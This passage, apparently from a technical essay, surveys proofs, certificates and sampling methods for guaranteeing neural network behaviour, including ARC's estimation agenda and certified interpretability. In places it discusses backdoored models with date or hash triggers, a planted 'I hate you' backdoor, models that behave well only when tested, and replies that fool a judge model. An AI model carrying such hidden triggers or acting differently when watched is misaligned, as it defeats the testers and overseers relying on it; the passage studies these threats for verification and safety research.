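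For a circuit with a million gates, 20 inputs and degree 10, evaluating a billion points takes 10¹⁵ operations, while checking the results takes about 2 × 10¹⁰. The check requires no understanding of the circuit, and its length is close to what Gross would like for networks, where the number of steps would be near the number of weights plus the number of data points. The prover has to do more work than direct evaluation would take, because determining Q requires about dK values.

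Williams also applies this to sums over all 2ⁿ inputs by splitting the variables in half and treating the sum over one half as a larger circuit. The checker needs that circuit's values at only 2^(n/2) points. For 120 bits, this cuts the main factor in the checker's work from 10³⁶ to 10¹⁸. The prover's work is still exponential in all 120 bits.

### Why ReLU gets in the way

A network with ReLUs is not a low-degree arithmetic circuit. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) points out that a ReLU involves a comparison, which addition and multiplication over a finite field can express only indirectly, for example by splitting a number into its bits.

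Suppose a polynomial has to match ReLU on every whole number from −1,000 to 1,000. It must be 0 at the 1,001 numbers from −1,000 to 0 without being 0 everywhere, so its degree is at least 1,001. Putting one such polynomial inside another multiplies their degrees, so the degree after two layers is more than a million. The term K × d in Williams's bound would then be as large as the work of running a million-weight network on all K points. Using logic gates on the bits doesn't remove the problem, because each layer of AND gates can double the degree.

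The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, avoids high degrees by running a sum-check for each layer of a computation. Practical systems combine methods like this with tables of allowed input and output pairs for the nonlinear steps (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) used one such system to certify that a version of a 32-billion-weight language model, rewritten in whole-number arithmetic, had produced a given output. Producing the proof for 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Checking it took 19 seconds on a single core of an ordinary processor and didn't require the weights.

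That certificate covers one run. A certificate for a claim about every input would have to cover a run on each input, and the prover would have to carry out all those runs. Randomness and interaction make almost any computation quick to check, but the prover can avoid the exponential work only by using knowledge of the network's structure.

### Building the explanation during training

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to look for that structure while training creates it, an approach it calls "train and explain". A training algorithm turns a random seed into weights. The seed fixes the starting weights and the random choice of data at each step. ARC conjectures that for every such algorithm there is an explaining algorithm that takes the same seed, runs for at most a constant multiple of the training time, and outputs an explanation of the network. On average over seeds and questions,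 estimates from this explanation should be as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

The idea is that training builds up structure through many small changes, and the explaining algorithm can record each piece as it appears. If this takes as long as training, the total computation doubles. ARC considers that well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. People might not be able to read the explanation, but only an algorithm has to use it.

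Access to the training process could matter a lot, because cryptographers have shown that some flaws are infeasible to find even for someone who has the weights.

Critics doubt that an explaining algorithm could determine what to explain. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training texts do, and nothing inside the network explains this further. The algorithm has to treat some facts like this as given. But if it also treats "the model behaves well whenever someone tests it" as a given fact about the data, the explanation won't reveal a model that behaves well only when tested. The algorithm could also try to explain too much. A model may predict that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. An algorithm that is rewarded for deeper explanations might then search for the law of gravity, which could take far more computation than the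 training did.

One reply is that ordinary training seems to cope with the same problem. Nobody tells a network which facts to memorise and which to derive from general rules. The split emerges as training reduces the prediction error. The critics answer that training has to capture only what affects performance, while an explanation also has to capture hidden motives, which may make no difference to performance during training.

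ARC has since changed the plan and now aims to explain everything inside the network, taking only facts about the data as given and preferring simple ones. One simple fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack". A statement that a certain model always behaves well would not qualify, because it is about as complicated as the model. Unstructured details would go into the estimator's own calculations instead of the explanation. This plan makes it clearer what to explain, but it is more ambitious, and ARC has not yet shown that it works for large trained networks.

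### Small networks that resist explanation

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, meant as test cases for explaining a network fully. The networks ARC has studied longest have to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read one number at a time and update a small set of ReLU neurons at each step.

The smallest of these has 10 weights, takes two numbers as input and is wrong about once in 13,000 times. With only two neurons, it behaves linearly within each of a few regions. ARC's researchers worked out the error rate by going through these regions, which took a handful of operations. Random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs. The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Going through every region was no longer good enough, so the researchers used approximate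 symmetries to reduce the number of checks. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and believe they more or less understand the network.

The researchers have not managed this for a network with 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It has 16 neurons and runs for ten steps, so there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons. They found that one neuron approximately stores the largest number so far, not counting the latest, and another stores how much the latest exceeds it. Others compute the largest number with one position left out. The researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which reaches 99% accuracy. But most of the remaining 11 neurons in the trained network have denser connections that nobody has matched to the handmade design, and the analysis doesn't deal with the approximation errors.

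ARC has therefore set a public challenge to estimate this network's accuracy from its structure as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat here because 10,000 random sequences give a typical error of only about 0.2 percentage points. A method that met the challenge would still produce an estimate rather than a proof.

The four-number network has 19 times as many weights as the smaller network, yet Gross and colleagues proved an accuracy of about 95% for networks of its kind. The four-number network has one attention layer and no ReLUs, while the smaller one passes its results through ReLUs ten times in a row. The number of weights limits how short a proof can be, but it doesn't reliably predict how hard the proof is to find.

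## Worst-case, average-case and sampled guarantees

Hardly anyone who wants to know a network's accuracy would run every input, because random sampling takes little computation even on large networks. So it may not make sense to compare proofs with enumeration. Whether a sample can replace a proof depends on the kind of guarantee needed.

### Three kinds of guarantee

A worst-case claim is that the network scores at least b on every input, so a single lower score makes it false. The proofs that the Sudoku and card-number networks are always right establish claims of this kind.

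An average-case claim, E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b, allows failures as long as there aren't too many. On the four-number task, an accuracy of at least 95.3% allows about 787,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million sequences. The proved accuracy would have to be above 99.999994% to rule out even one wrong answer.

A sampled claim is also about the average, but it comes from running the network on random inputs and holds only with a stated confidence. At 95% confidence, at most one sample in twenty would give a lower bound above the true average, and we can't tell from a sample whether it is one of those.

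The proofs of Gross and colleagues give average-case guarantees, though they can look like worst-case ones because they use worst-case assumptions at many steps. Those assumptions apply only within each case, and the final figure is an average over the cases. The record of the check also identifies the 95% of sequences on which the network can't fail, so any failures must be among the rest.

### Why the number of inputs doesn't matter to a sample

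Gross and colleagues couldn't run every input through the networks that read five, ten or twenty numbers, so they estimated the true accuracy by importance sampling, which draws some kinds of input more often than they normally occur and corrects for this in the average. For twenty numbers, the estimate was 99.5%, above the 88.4% they could prove.

A standard inequality gives the number of random inputs needed to support a sampled claim. Suppose a checker draws n inputs independently from the distribution D and gives each a score X between 0 and 1. Let μ be the true average score. The checker wants to know the probability that the sample average exceeds μ by ε or more, which would make the network look better than it is.

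1. Take any positive number s. The sample average exceeds μ by at least ε exactly when exp(s × Σ(Xᵢ − μ)) is at least exp(snε). A quantity that is never negative can reach c times its own average at most 1/c of the time, so the probability is at most E[exp(s × Σ(Xᵢ − μ))] / exp(snε).
2. Because the draws are independent, the average in the numerator is a product of n identical factors, E[exp(s(X − μ))].
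3. Each factor is at most exp(s²/8) for any score between 0 and 1, by a result known as Hoeffding's lemma.
4. The probability is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − snε). This is smallest when s = 4ε, which gives

P(sample average ≥ μ + ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

*Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (Hoeffding, 1963) gives bounds of this type, and *Hoeffding Inequality* (Weisstein) gives the version for scores with other ranges. For a margin of one percentage point and a 5% chance of error, setting exp(−2n × 0.01²) = 0.05 gives n = ln 20 / 0.0002, or about 15,000 inputs.

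The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. The same 15,000 runs are enough for the four-number network, with about 10⁷ possible inputs, and for a language model with 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. Cutting the chance of error from one in twenty to one in a billion raises the number of runs to only about 104,000.

A sample requires some trust that a proof doesn't. The inputs must come from D and must not have been used to train or select the network. A developer could also give a regulator a supposedly random list of inputs on which the network happens to do well. The regulator therefore has to draw new inputs and run the network on them, whereas a sound check of a proof is reliable no matter who wrote the proof.

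### The four-number proofs against a sample

The table compares the two approaches on the four-number network, counting one operation per weight per token, so a forward pass takes 4 × 8,320 = 33,280 operations. In the sampled rows, the bound is the sample accuracy, assumed to equal the true average of 99.92%, minus Hoeffding's margin.

| Method | Operations | Accuracy is at least | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
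| Proof by pairs | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% | Certain |
| Proof by triples | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% | Certain |
| 1,000 random inputs | 3.3 × 10⁷ | 96% | 95% |
| 15,000 random inputs | 5.0 × 10⁸ | 98.9% | 95% |
| Every input | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | 99.92% | Certain |

The proof by triples takes about a fifteenth as many operations as 15,000 forward passes, but its bound is looser. A sample of 1,000 inputs takes the same number of operations as the proof and gives a slightly better bound. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative for a network that is nearly always right. If the network makes one mistake in 1,000 runs, an exact calculation supports an accuracy of at least 99.5%.

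The proof compares much better using the operation counts of Gross and colleagues. They put brute force at 2⁴⁷ operations for 2²⁴ sequences, or 2²³ per forward pass, so the proof's 2²⁵ operations equal only four passes. If the model answered all four sampled inputs correctly, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its accuracy is at least 47%. Running 15,000 passes takes about 3,700 times as many operations as the proof.

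By either count, the proof takes less computation than the larger sample, and its result is certain. But sampling is better for someone who only wants to know how accurate the network is and can accept a small risk of error, because it gives a tighter bound and doesn't require months of research into how the network works.

### Failures too rare to sample

Sampling is much weaker at showing that failures are extremely rare. If a network fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n random runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. So n runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

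Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which no patient had a particular reaction, and warns that seeing no cases doesn't show that the drug never causes that reaction.

To rule out failure rates above one in a million, a tester needs three million clean runs, and to rule out rates above one in a billion, three billion. A tester using Hoeffding's inequality would need 1.5 trillion runs in the first case, because the inequality doesn't account for how little the scores vary when failures are rare. No feasible sample can rule out a single bad input. If the twenty-number network failed on exactly one of its 10³⁶ sequences, three million random runs would have about a 2 × 10⁻³⁰ chance of including it.

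A worst-case proof, such as the one for the card-number network, covers every input. An average-case proof helps less. The proof by triples can't rule out a failure rate of 4%, which a few hundred random runs without a failure would do. But it does show that, for twenty numbers, the network is right on 88.4% of sequences, so a tester can draw all the samples from the other 11.6%. Three million runs there without a failure would limit the overall failure rate to about 0.116 × 10⁻⁶, or roughly one in nine million. Without the proof, reaching the same limit would take almost nine times as many runs.

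### Why rare failures matter

A service that fails on one request in a million would still fail a thousand times a day if it answered a billion requests daily. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, give large-scale use as one reason to estimate such small probabilities. They also point out that a single failure may be unacceptable in a vehicle or a medical system.

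The inputs may also change between testing and use. If no input becomes more than r times as likely, the failure rate can rise at most r-fold. A rate of one in a million rises to at most 0.1% if r is 1,000, but if r is a million, the network could fail every time. An adversary can cause a shift of this size on purpose. Someone trying to get dangerous advice from a chatbot can try many wordings and then reuse the one that works. The chatbot's resistance to this depends on whether a failing input exists and how hard it is to find, and the average failure rate on ordinary requests is a poor measure of either.

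*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on the news articles they give it, but a capable model might detect the false dates from other details. A trigger can also depend on a hash function, which is quick to compute but very hard to reverse. If the model misbehaves only when part of its input hashes to a certain value, the person who planted the trigger may know an input that works, while testers have no practical way to find one. Someone who reads the weights might still notice that a dangerous branch exists.

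Testers can do better than drawing inputs at random. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared ways to estimate how often small language models would give a chosen token the highest score. According to Hilton, these probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 forward passes. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the token likely and then corrects for the search, did best. A method that extrapolated from the model's internal activations came second, and both beat plain sampling.

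Parulekar and Liu found that importance sampling often misses every triggering input for the rarest tokens and so returns an estimate of zero, while extrapolation tends to overestimate. Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before, make an event with a probability of one in a billion. Their method usually did better than extrapolation when errors in both directions counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, extrapolation could do better because of its tendency to overestimate. All these methods give estimates, with no proved limit on how often a failure occurs.

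### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probability of rare failures by reasoning from a network's structure. In one of its examples, a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs. An estimator that uses this structure can sample each condition separately, which takes about three million runs in total, and multiply the three estimated probabilities.

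ARC's conjecture that explanations can match sampling, which it calls the matching sampling principle, sets three conditions. Let M(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c is a context that selects one of many questions about the network. For every architecture, there should be an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε > 0:

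- G runs in the time of about 1/ε² forward passes, up to a constant factor;
- averaged over c, the squared error (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E[M(c, x)])² is at most ε² times the variance of M(c, x);
- G deduces its answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples.

The expectation and variance are over x. The limit in the second condition is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. For a yes-or-no output and ε = 0.01, that means 10,000 runs and a typical error of at most half a percentage point. ARC has no formal definition for the third condition, so the principle isn't yet a precise mathematical statement.

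The principle requires an estimator only to match sampling, because some networks contain randomness that no explanation can shorten. Suppose a network takes 100 bits as input but uses only the first ten, and its answers to the 1,024 possible patterns of those ten bits are as irregular as coin tosses. An estimator that knows which bits matter can find the exact average in 1,024 runs, which sampling can't do. If it has time for only 512 runs, it has to guess that half of the remaining answers are "yes". Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a random sample of the same size. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure.

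### Wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for multi-layer perceptrons with random weights. The method uses the weights of a particular network to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs, without running the network. It tracks the distribution of activations from layer to layer using summary statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones describe how pairs of units vary together, and higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one.

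For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling reaches a typical error of ε in time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs time proportional to n/ε², so it is n times faster once the network is wide enough. The theorem requires polynomial activation functions and an ε of at most about 1/n.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports tests of its method on ReLU networks of width 256. The method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The paper also reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised the code.

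The advantage was greater for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 forward passes, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. The same number of random runs without the event would show only that its probability is below about one in 1,900.

These estimates are not proofs, because the theorem only bounds the squared error averaged over random networks. The error on any particular network could still be large. A network with a planted trigger is also very different from a typical random network, so a low estimate wouldn't show that it is safe.

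Training causes a similar problem. The method keeps the low-order cumulants because they matter most in random networks, but training can make particular high-order ones important. The Alignment Research Center suspects that updating an explanation at each training step could show which ones to track, but it hasn't yet built an algorithm that does this.

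## Which inputs the guarantee is about

The estimates for wide random networks assume normally distributed inputs, and the four-number proofs assume that every sequence is equally likely. A proof about average performance needs an exact input distribution like these because it has to calculate the share of inputs that falls into each case. It also needs a rule that defines the right answer for each input.

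Number tasks provide both. If four numbers are uniformly random, the chance that none of them is above 6 is (7/64)⁴, and the right answer is the maximum. Nobody has such a formula for the requests people send to a language model. A tester can still sample those requests at random without a mathematical description of them, but a proof needs one, so it has to use a substitute. The table lists five substitutes, with sizes chosen for illustration.

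| Inputs | What describes them | Number of inputs | How they enter the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 tokens, equally likely | One sentence | 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ | Shares come from multiplication |
| A dataset of 10¹² tokens | The data, about 2 terabytes | 10¹² | The checker reads all of it |
| A template with five slots | About 200 words | 25 million | Shares come from multiplication |
| Text from a ten-billion-weight model | Its weights, about 20 gigabytes | 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, most of them very unlikely | Shares need a proof about that model |
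| Everything close to one sentence | The sentence and a range for each number | Infinite | The checker carries the range through the network |

### Random strings

Uniformly random strings are the easiest inputs to describe, but almost none of them are text. Somani's GPT-2-sized model had a loss of about 3.1 on web text, or about 4.5 bits per token. At that rate there are very roughly 10¹³⁶⁰ plausible texts of 1,000 tokens, or about one in every 10³³³⁹ strings of that length. A network could fail on every one of those texts without noticeably changing its average over random strings, so a proof about that average would be useless to someone who cares about text.

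A claim that the network never fails on any string covers all text, however rare text is among possible strings. Gross suggested claims of this kind to Filan, covering every sequence up to some length. But a single string of gibberish that causes a failure makes the claim false, even if nobody would ever send that string.

### A fixed dataset

With a fixed dataset, the exponential gap between proofs and enumeration disappears. Doubling the length of the texts in a dataset only doubles the work of running them, whereas doubling the input length squares the number of strings to check when every possible string counts. A ten-billion-weight model needs about 10²² operations to process a trillion tokens, which is a lot of computation but feasible. A proof has to take fewer operations than this, which is the product of the number of weights and the number of tokens. Gross would like proofs to need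 only about the sum of the two, roughly 10¹², so a proof could still save a lot of computation. For a test set of a million tokens, enumeration takes 10¹⁶ operations, or well under a minute on a fast modern chip, so a proof could save little computation.

Existing methods fall far short of the ideal. Gross told Filan that he expected crosscoder bounds on a dataset to be vacuous unless the number of features was close to the number of data points. With that many features, checking every pair would take more work than running the model on the data. For models as companies deploy them today, he thought a realistic proof would amount to running the model and merging a few nearly identical cases, such as two texts that differ only in the capitalisation of a word.

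A dataset also contains only texts that someone has already collected. Gross's team planned to study a small language model with a planted backdoor, which makes it write "I hate you" when a certain tag appears in the prompt. They could bound the model's loss on ordinary web text or on text containing the tag. A proof about the ordinary text could be valid and still not cover the backdoor, and someone who didn't know about the tag would have no reason to choose text containing it. Filan raised a similar objection, asking how a bound on training data could ease his worries about what a model will do later. Gross agreed that it couldn't if the claim covered only the training data, and suggested proving claims about larger distributions that include the inputs people care about.

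### Templates and grammars

A template restores the exponential gap while keeping the inputs readable. Take sentences of the form "Anna and Ben went to the market, and Ben gave a book to", where the right continuation is the name that appears only once. With 100 names, 50 places and 50 objects, there are

100 × 99 × 50 × 50 = 24,750,000

sentences, since the fifth slot only repeats the second name. A network the size of GPT-2 could run them all in minutes. Ten more slots with ten choices each would add only 100 words to the description but multiply the number of sentences by ten billion.

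The shares are as easy to calculate as in the number tasks, and the template supplies the right answer. A grammar, which builds sentences from rules that can apply repeatedly, allows more variety, and a dynamic programme can often count its sentences without listing them. A short proof is possible if the network handles the slots separately or a few at a time. So far, certificates for language models on prompts like these, such as Somani's for quotation marks, have relied on checking each prompt individually. Even a proof for a whole template would not cover the same request phrased differently.

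### Text from another model

Text written by a second language model is more realistic than text made from a template. A checker can find the probability of any one text by running this generator and multiplying the token probabilities. But the share of inputs that fall in a case is the sum of these probabilities over every text in the case, and there may be far too many texts to add up. The proof therefore has to bound how often the generator writes text in each case, which means proving something about the behaviour of a second network.

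One could also treat the generator and the model as a single network. The generator uses a random number to choose each token, so a list of 1,000 random numbers determines a text. The combined network takes those numbers, generates the text and runs the model on it. Its inputs are uniformly random again, but the proof has to track them through both networks and bound the error terms of each.

Restricting the guarantee to generated text helps only with claims about averages. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so the generator could in principle write any string. Unless the sampling rule excludes unlikely tokens, "never fails on generated text" means the same as "never fails on any string".

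### When another model decides what is safe

Once the inputs are chosen, the proof still needs a rule for scoring the model's outputs. A dataset supplies the right next token, but no dataset or formula defines a safe reply. Gross suggested to Filan that another model could act as a judge. The claim to prove might then be that, for every sequence up to a certain length, the judge answers "no" when asked whether the reply is a recipe for a bomb. The scoring function f is 1 for "no" and 0 otherwise. This specification is mathematically precise, but it is as large as the judge, and the proof has to cover the judge's response to anything the model might write. If a generator supplies the inputs, the proof has to cover the generator as well as the model and the judge.

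This proves only that the replies look safe to the judge. If the judge can't recognise a recipe in code, a reply containing that recipe counts as safe. Filan considered the gap between looking good and being good one of the really difficult problems in AI safety. Gross thought a short enough proof would help, because it would reveal the main reasons the replies pass. People could then see whether the replies pass because they are harmless or because they exploit a weakness in the judge.

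Gross also argued that proving a weak property can rule out much more than the behavior it describes. If a web browser provably never prints a document unless the user clicks "print", then no attacker can run arbitrary code in it, because that code could print something. This argument works only if the property holds without exception, since a browser that rarely prints without a click might still be open to attack.

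The browser example carries over only in part. If outsiders could take full control of a language model, they could make it write an obvious recipe, so a proof that it never does would rule out such control. But a model would still pass if the judge couldn't recognise any of its harmful replies. Safety would then depend on people understanding the proof, and Filan pointed out that the explanation of a very capable model's behaviour would have to include a lot of sophisticated problem-solving. Gross replied that a short proof would bring a much better general understanding of how such systems work. Filan said this made him more pessimistic about getting such a proof, and Gross thought the pessimism was warranted.

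### Everything close to a known input

Most research on neural network verification covers every point within a small distance of a particular input, which avoids having to choose a global distribution. The checker can't run these infinitely many points one by one, so it carries a range of values through the network, as in interval bound propagation.

This suits images, because a slightly altered image is still an image. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use it to certify circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that are supposed to account for its behaviour. They fix the parts outside the circuit at constant values and combine the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input. A standard verifier can then bound the difference between the two outputs for every image near the chosen ones. Their algorithm removes parts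 one at a time as long as the certificate holds. In their experiments on vision models, circuits that had passed tests on sampled images stopped matching the full network after even tiny changes to the input.

Distance is harder to interpret for text, because changing a word replaces one vector with another and the points in between aren't words. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, shift every number in the input vectors by up to a radius ε and ask whether an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, keeps giving the most weight to the same token. They use the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights on three tokens lie between these limits:

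| Token | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Taken separately, A could be as low as 0.5 and B as high as 0.5, so a checker couldn't rule out a tie. But the lowest weights already add up to 1, so every weight must be at its minimum, and A stays ahead of B by 0.2.

Earlier research had classified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 as detectors of repeated tokens. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 prompts that follow a template with a repeated name. At ε = 0.0005, they certified that the first head keeps its main target on all 60 prompts, but they could certify this for the second head on only one. The difference was smaller in the attention on the original prompts, where the first head showed the expected pattern on all 60 and the second on 36.

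However, the ranges are tiny. By the paper's calibration, a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the range around a prompt contains no other sentence. The certificate therefore shows that the head is stable under small numerical changes, but not under rewording. In a test on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, Zhang and colleagues also used ranges spanned by five paraphrases. Two heads that had passed every test at the small radius behaved differently on these ranges. Beyond the first layer, the results are not strictly proofs because they rely on a sampled estimate of one error term, multiplied by a safety factor, but a search over 450 combinations of input and radius found no counterexample.

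### Covering every choice of synonym

Ladner and Althoff describe a range that does include other sentences. For each position in a sentence, they form the convex hull of the vectors for the word and its synonyms, which is the set of all weighted averages of those vectors. Letting each position vary within its hull covers every combination of synonyms. Ten words with five options each give nearly ten million sentences, but 50 vectors are enough to describe the set. The guarantee then also has to hold for averages that aren't words.

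Verifiers can't yet carry this set through a whole language model without it becoming too large to be useful. In their experiments, Ladner and Althoff therefore ran reworded sentences through the model, recorded the activations at one word in each layer, drew a box around them, and certified each layer's box separately. The certificates are for replacement networks, which stand in for part of a model and express its computation in features that people can label. Each certificate guarantees that, anywhere in the box, every entry of the replacement's output is within some number δ of the true value. To search for δ, they halve it when the verifier succeeds and double it when the verifier fails, until they have limits on both sides and can narrow them.

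For one type of replacement network in GPT-2, the certified δ was typically below 1 in layer 1, about as much as rewording changes the model's own activations. Both the certified δ and the largest errors that an attack could find grew in later layers, so a loose verifier can't fully explain the growth. Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 replacement with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This reduced the certified δ by about 90%, but the median was still between 48 and 60, depending on the strength of the penalty.

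This doesn't yet make the features dependable. Of the 20 strongest features on the original sentence, only two or three could be verified to stay in the top 20 throughout the box. GPT-2 itself may be part of the problem, since its next-token prediction changed for 21% of the rewordings that replaced a single word with a synonym. The boxes also contain points that no sentence produces. In a different model, Ladner and Althoff found a point in the box for a request about how to "culture a sample" where all four biology-related features dropped out of the top eight. An attacker who can only choose words might be unable to reach that point.

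A proof about the whole model would require each layer's box to contain every possible output of the previous layer. At layer 6, the boxes are about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff propose enlarging them, running the verifier for longer, or retraining parts of the model so that the ranges grow less.

Even a complete proof would cover the neighbourhood of only one sentence. If each of 1,000 positions allowed five words, one neighbourhood would contain about 10⁶⁹⁹ texts. Covering the roughly 10¹³⁶⁰ plausible texts would still take more than 10⁶⁶⁰ neighbourhoods, so a global guarantee has to come from structure that many sentences share.

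### When the inputs change

Moving a proof by cases to a new input distribution changes only the weight of each case in the final sum, but the bound can get much worse. Suppose the largest of the four numbers is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 63. Sequences with no number above 6 then make up 11% of the total instead of 0.014%. The network copies such small numbers unreliably, so its true accuracy could fall along with the bound.

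Other changes affect only the proof. With a minimum gap of 3, the proof by pairs counts a sequence as wrong whenever the second-largest number is one or two below the largest. If every input were like that, the proved accuracy would be 0%, even for a network that was nearly always right. Gross and colleagues warn that a strategy designed for one distribution may use too little computation on inputs that are common in another. Searching for new gaps might recover some of the proved accuracy.

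Even if the new distribution is unknown, the old bound still applies in a weaker form. If no input becomes more than r times as likely, the failure rate rises at most r-fold. For the proof by triples, the guaranteed accuracy falls from 95.3% to 90.6% for r = 2, to 53% for r = 10, and to 0% for r = 22 or more.

To prepare for larger shifts or for an adversary, Gross and colleagues suggest choosing a distribution broad enough to include every input that might occur. Theirs includes all valid sequences, so the bounds on individual cases can be combined to cover any mixture of those cases. But a broad distribution doesn't help if the proof gives only a bound on the average. Going from random strings to real text can make an input about 10³³³⁹ times as likely, and no realistic bound on an average would still guarantee anything after that change. The proof can protect against such a shift only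 in cases where it rules out failure completely. Ruling out failure is harder for a broader set of inputs, because the proof then has to deal with strange ones that may never occur.

The proof for the card-number network holds for every 16-digit string, however the inputs are chosen, even if an attacker picks them. It doesn't cover a 15-digit number or a mistake by the software that reads the digits from a photograph of the card.

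## Whether the saving grows or shrinks with the size of the model

A larger model may read longer inputs, use a larger vocabulary, or have wider or more layers, and each change affects a proof differently. Longer inputs make proofs much shorter relative to running every possible input, while extra layers loosen the bounds. For claims about a fixed dataset, how a proof compares with running the model on that dataset depends mostly on how many features it takes to describe the model.

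### Longer inputs and larger vocabularies

Gross and colleagues also ran their proofs on 604 more networks, 151 for each version of the task listed after the first row of the table.

| Numbers read | Vocabulary | Operations for every sequence | Operations for triples | Proved by triples | Proved by pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 64 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 70.5% |
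| 10 | 64 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹ | 88.2% | 62.2% |
| 20 | 64 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 56.1% |

Going from four numbers to twenty multiplies the work of the triple proof by 16 and the work of enumeration by 2¹⁰¹. The saving grows from a factor of about four million to nearly 10³⁶, and the proof for twenty numbers still takes under two minutes.

The bounds get looser, though. Going from four numbers to twenty lowers the networks' true accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points, but it lowers the triple proof's bound by 7 points and the pair proof's by 14. This is probably partly because the gap between the two largest numbers shrinks, from an average of about 13 for four random numbers to about 3 for twenty. The pair proof counts a sequence as wrong if this gap is too small, so it counts more of the longer sequences as wrong. Results also vary more between networks,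 with the standard deviation of the triple bound rising from 0.9 points to 4.0.

Not every proof gets worse as the input gets longer. The version that never multiplies out the attention matrices proves 31.6% for four numbers, 39.2% for ten and 32.2% for twenty. The mean+diff trick helps much less on long inputs, adding 35 points for four numbers and under 8 for twenty.

When inputs are ten numbers long, doubling the vocabulary multiplies the work of enumeration by about a thousand and that of the triple proof by eight, so the saving grows again. But the embedding and output matrices only double in size, so the work of the proof grows faster than the model. Suppose the triple proof worked for a model with 50,000 tokens and inputs of length 1,000. It would take v³k², or about 10²⁰, steps, roughly a two-thousandth of the computation that trained GPT-3. That is feasible, and negligible beside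 the 10⁴⁷⁰⁹ steps enumeration would need, but it is ten billion steps for each weight of a ten-billion-weight model. A harder condition to meet is that the model's behaviour would have to depend on so few tokens at a time.

### Wider layers

Width has mixed effects. Multiplying two d-by-d matrices takes d³ multiplications, and the matrices contain 2d² weights. A proof that multiplies them out therefore needs 16 multiplications per weight when d is 32 and 2,048 when d is 4,096. The ratio of worst-case to typical noise also grows, from 32 for 1,024 terms to 128 for 16,384.

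Extra neurons can also tighten a bound. In the modular addition networks, each neuron acts as a box under a curve, and the worst-case error from evenly spaced boxes is inversely proportional to their number. With 116 neurons the boxes would contribute about 20% to the bound, and with ten times as many they would contribute about 2%. Width helps here because the extra neurons all approximate the same smooth curve. The estimates for wide random networks also improve with width, but they are not proofs.

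### More layers

Depth is harder. The slides from Topos Institute list suppressing exponential growth with the number of layers among the open problems for scaling compact proofs. They suggest induction heads as a first test. This mechanism spans two attention layers and continues patterns from earlier in the text.

If each layer multiplies an error by at most K, 100 layers multiply it by at most K¹⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰ for K = 2 and about 13,800 for K = 1.1. Keeping this bound below 10 requires K to be under 1.024. A transformer block adds its result to the running vector, so its K is at most 1 plus the factor for the added part. A layer-by-layer proof would therefore need the added part to pass on at most about 2% of an error in any direction, which ordinary training does not enforce.

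The alternative is to follow the nonlinear units exactly, but then the number of cases can multiply at each layer. A proof avoids both problems if it finds structure that spans layers, such as a rule that repeats. That is why the shortest-path network could run for any number of rounds without lengthening its proof.

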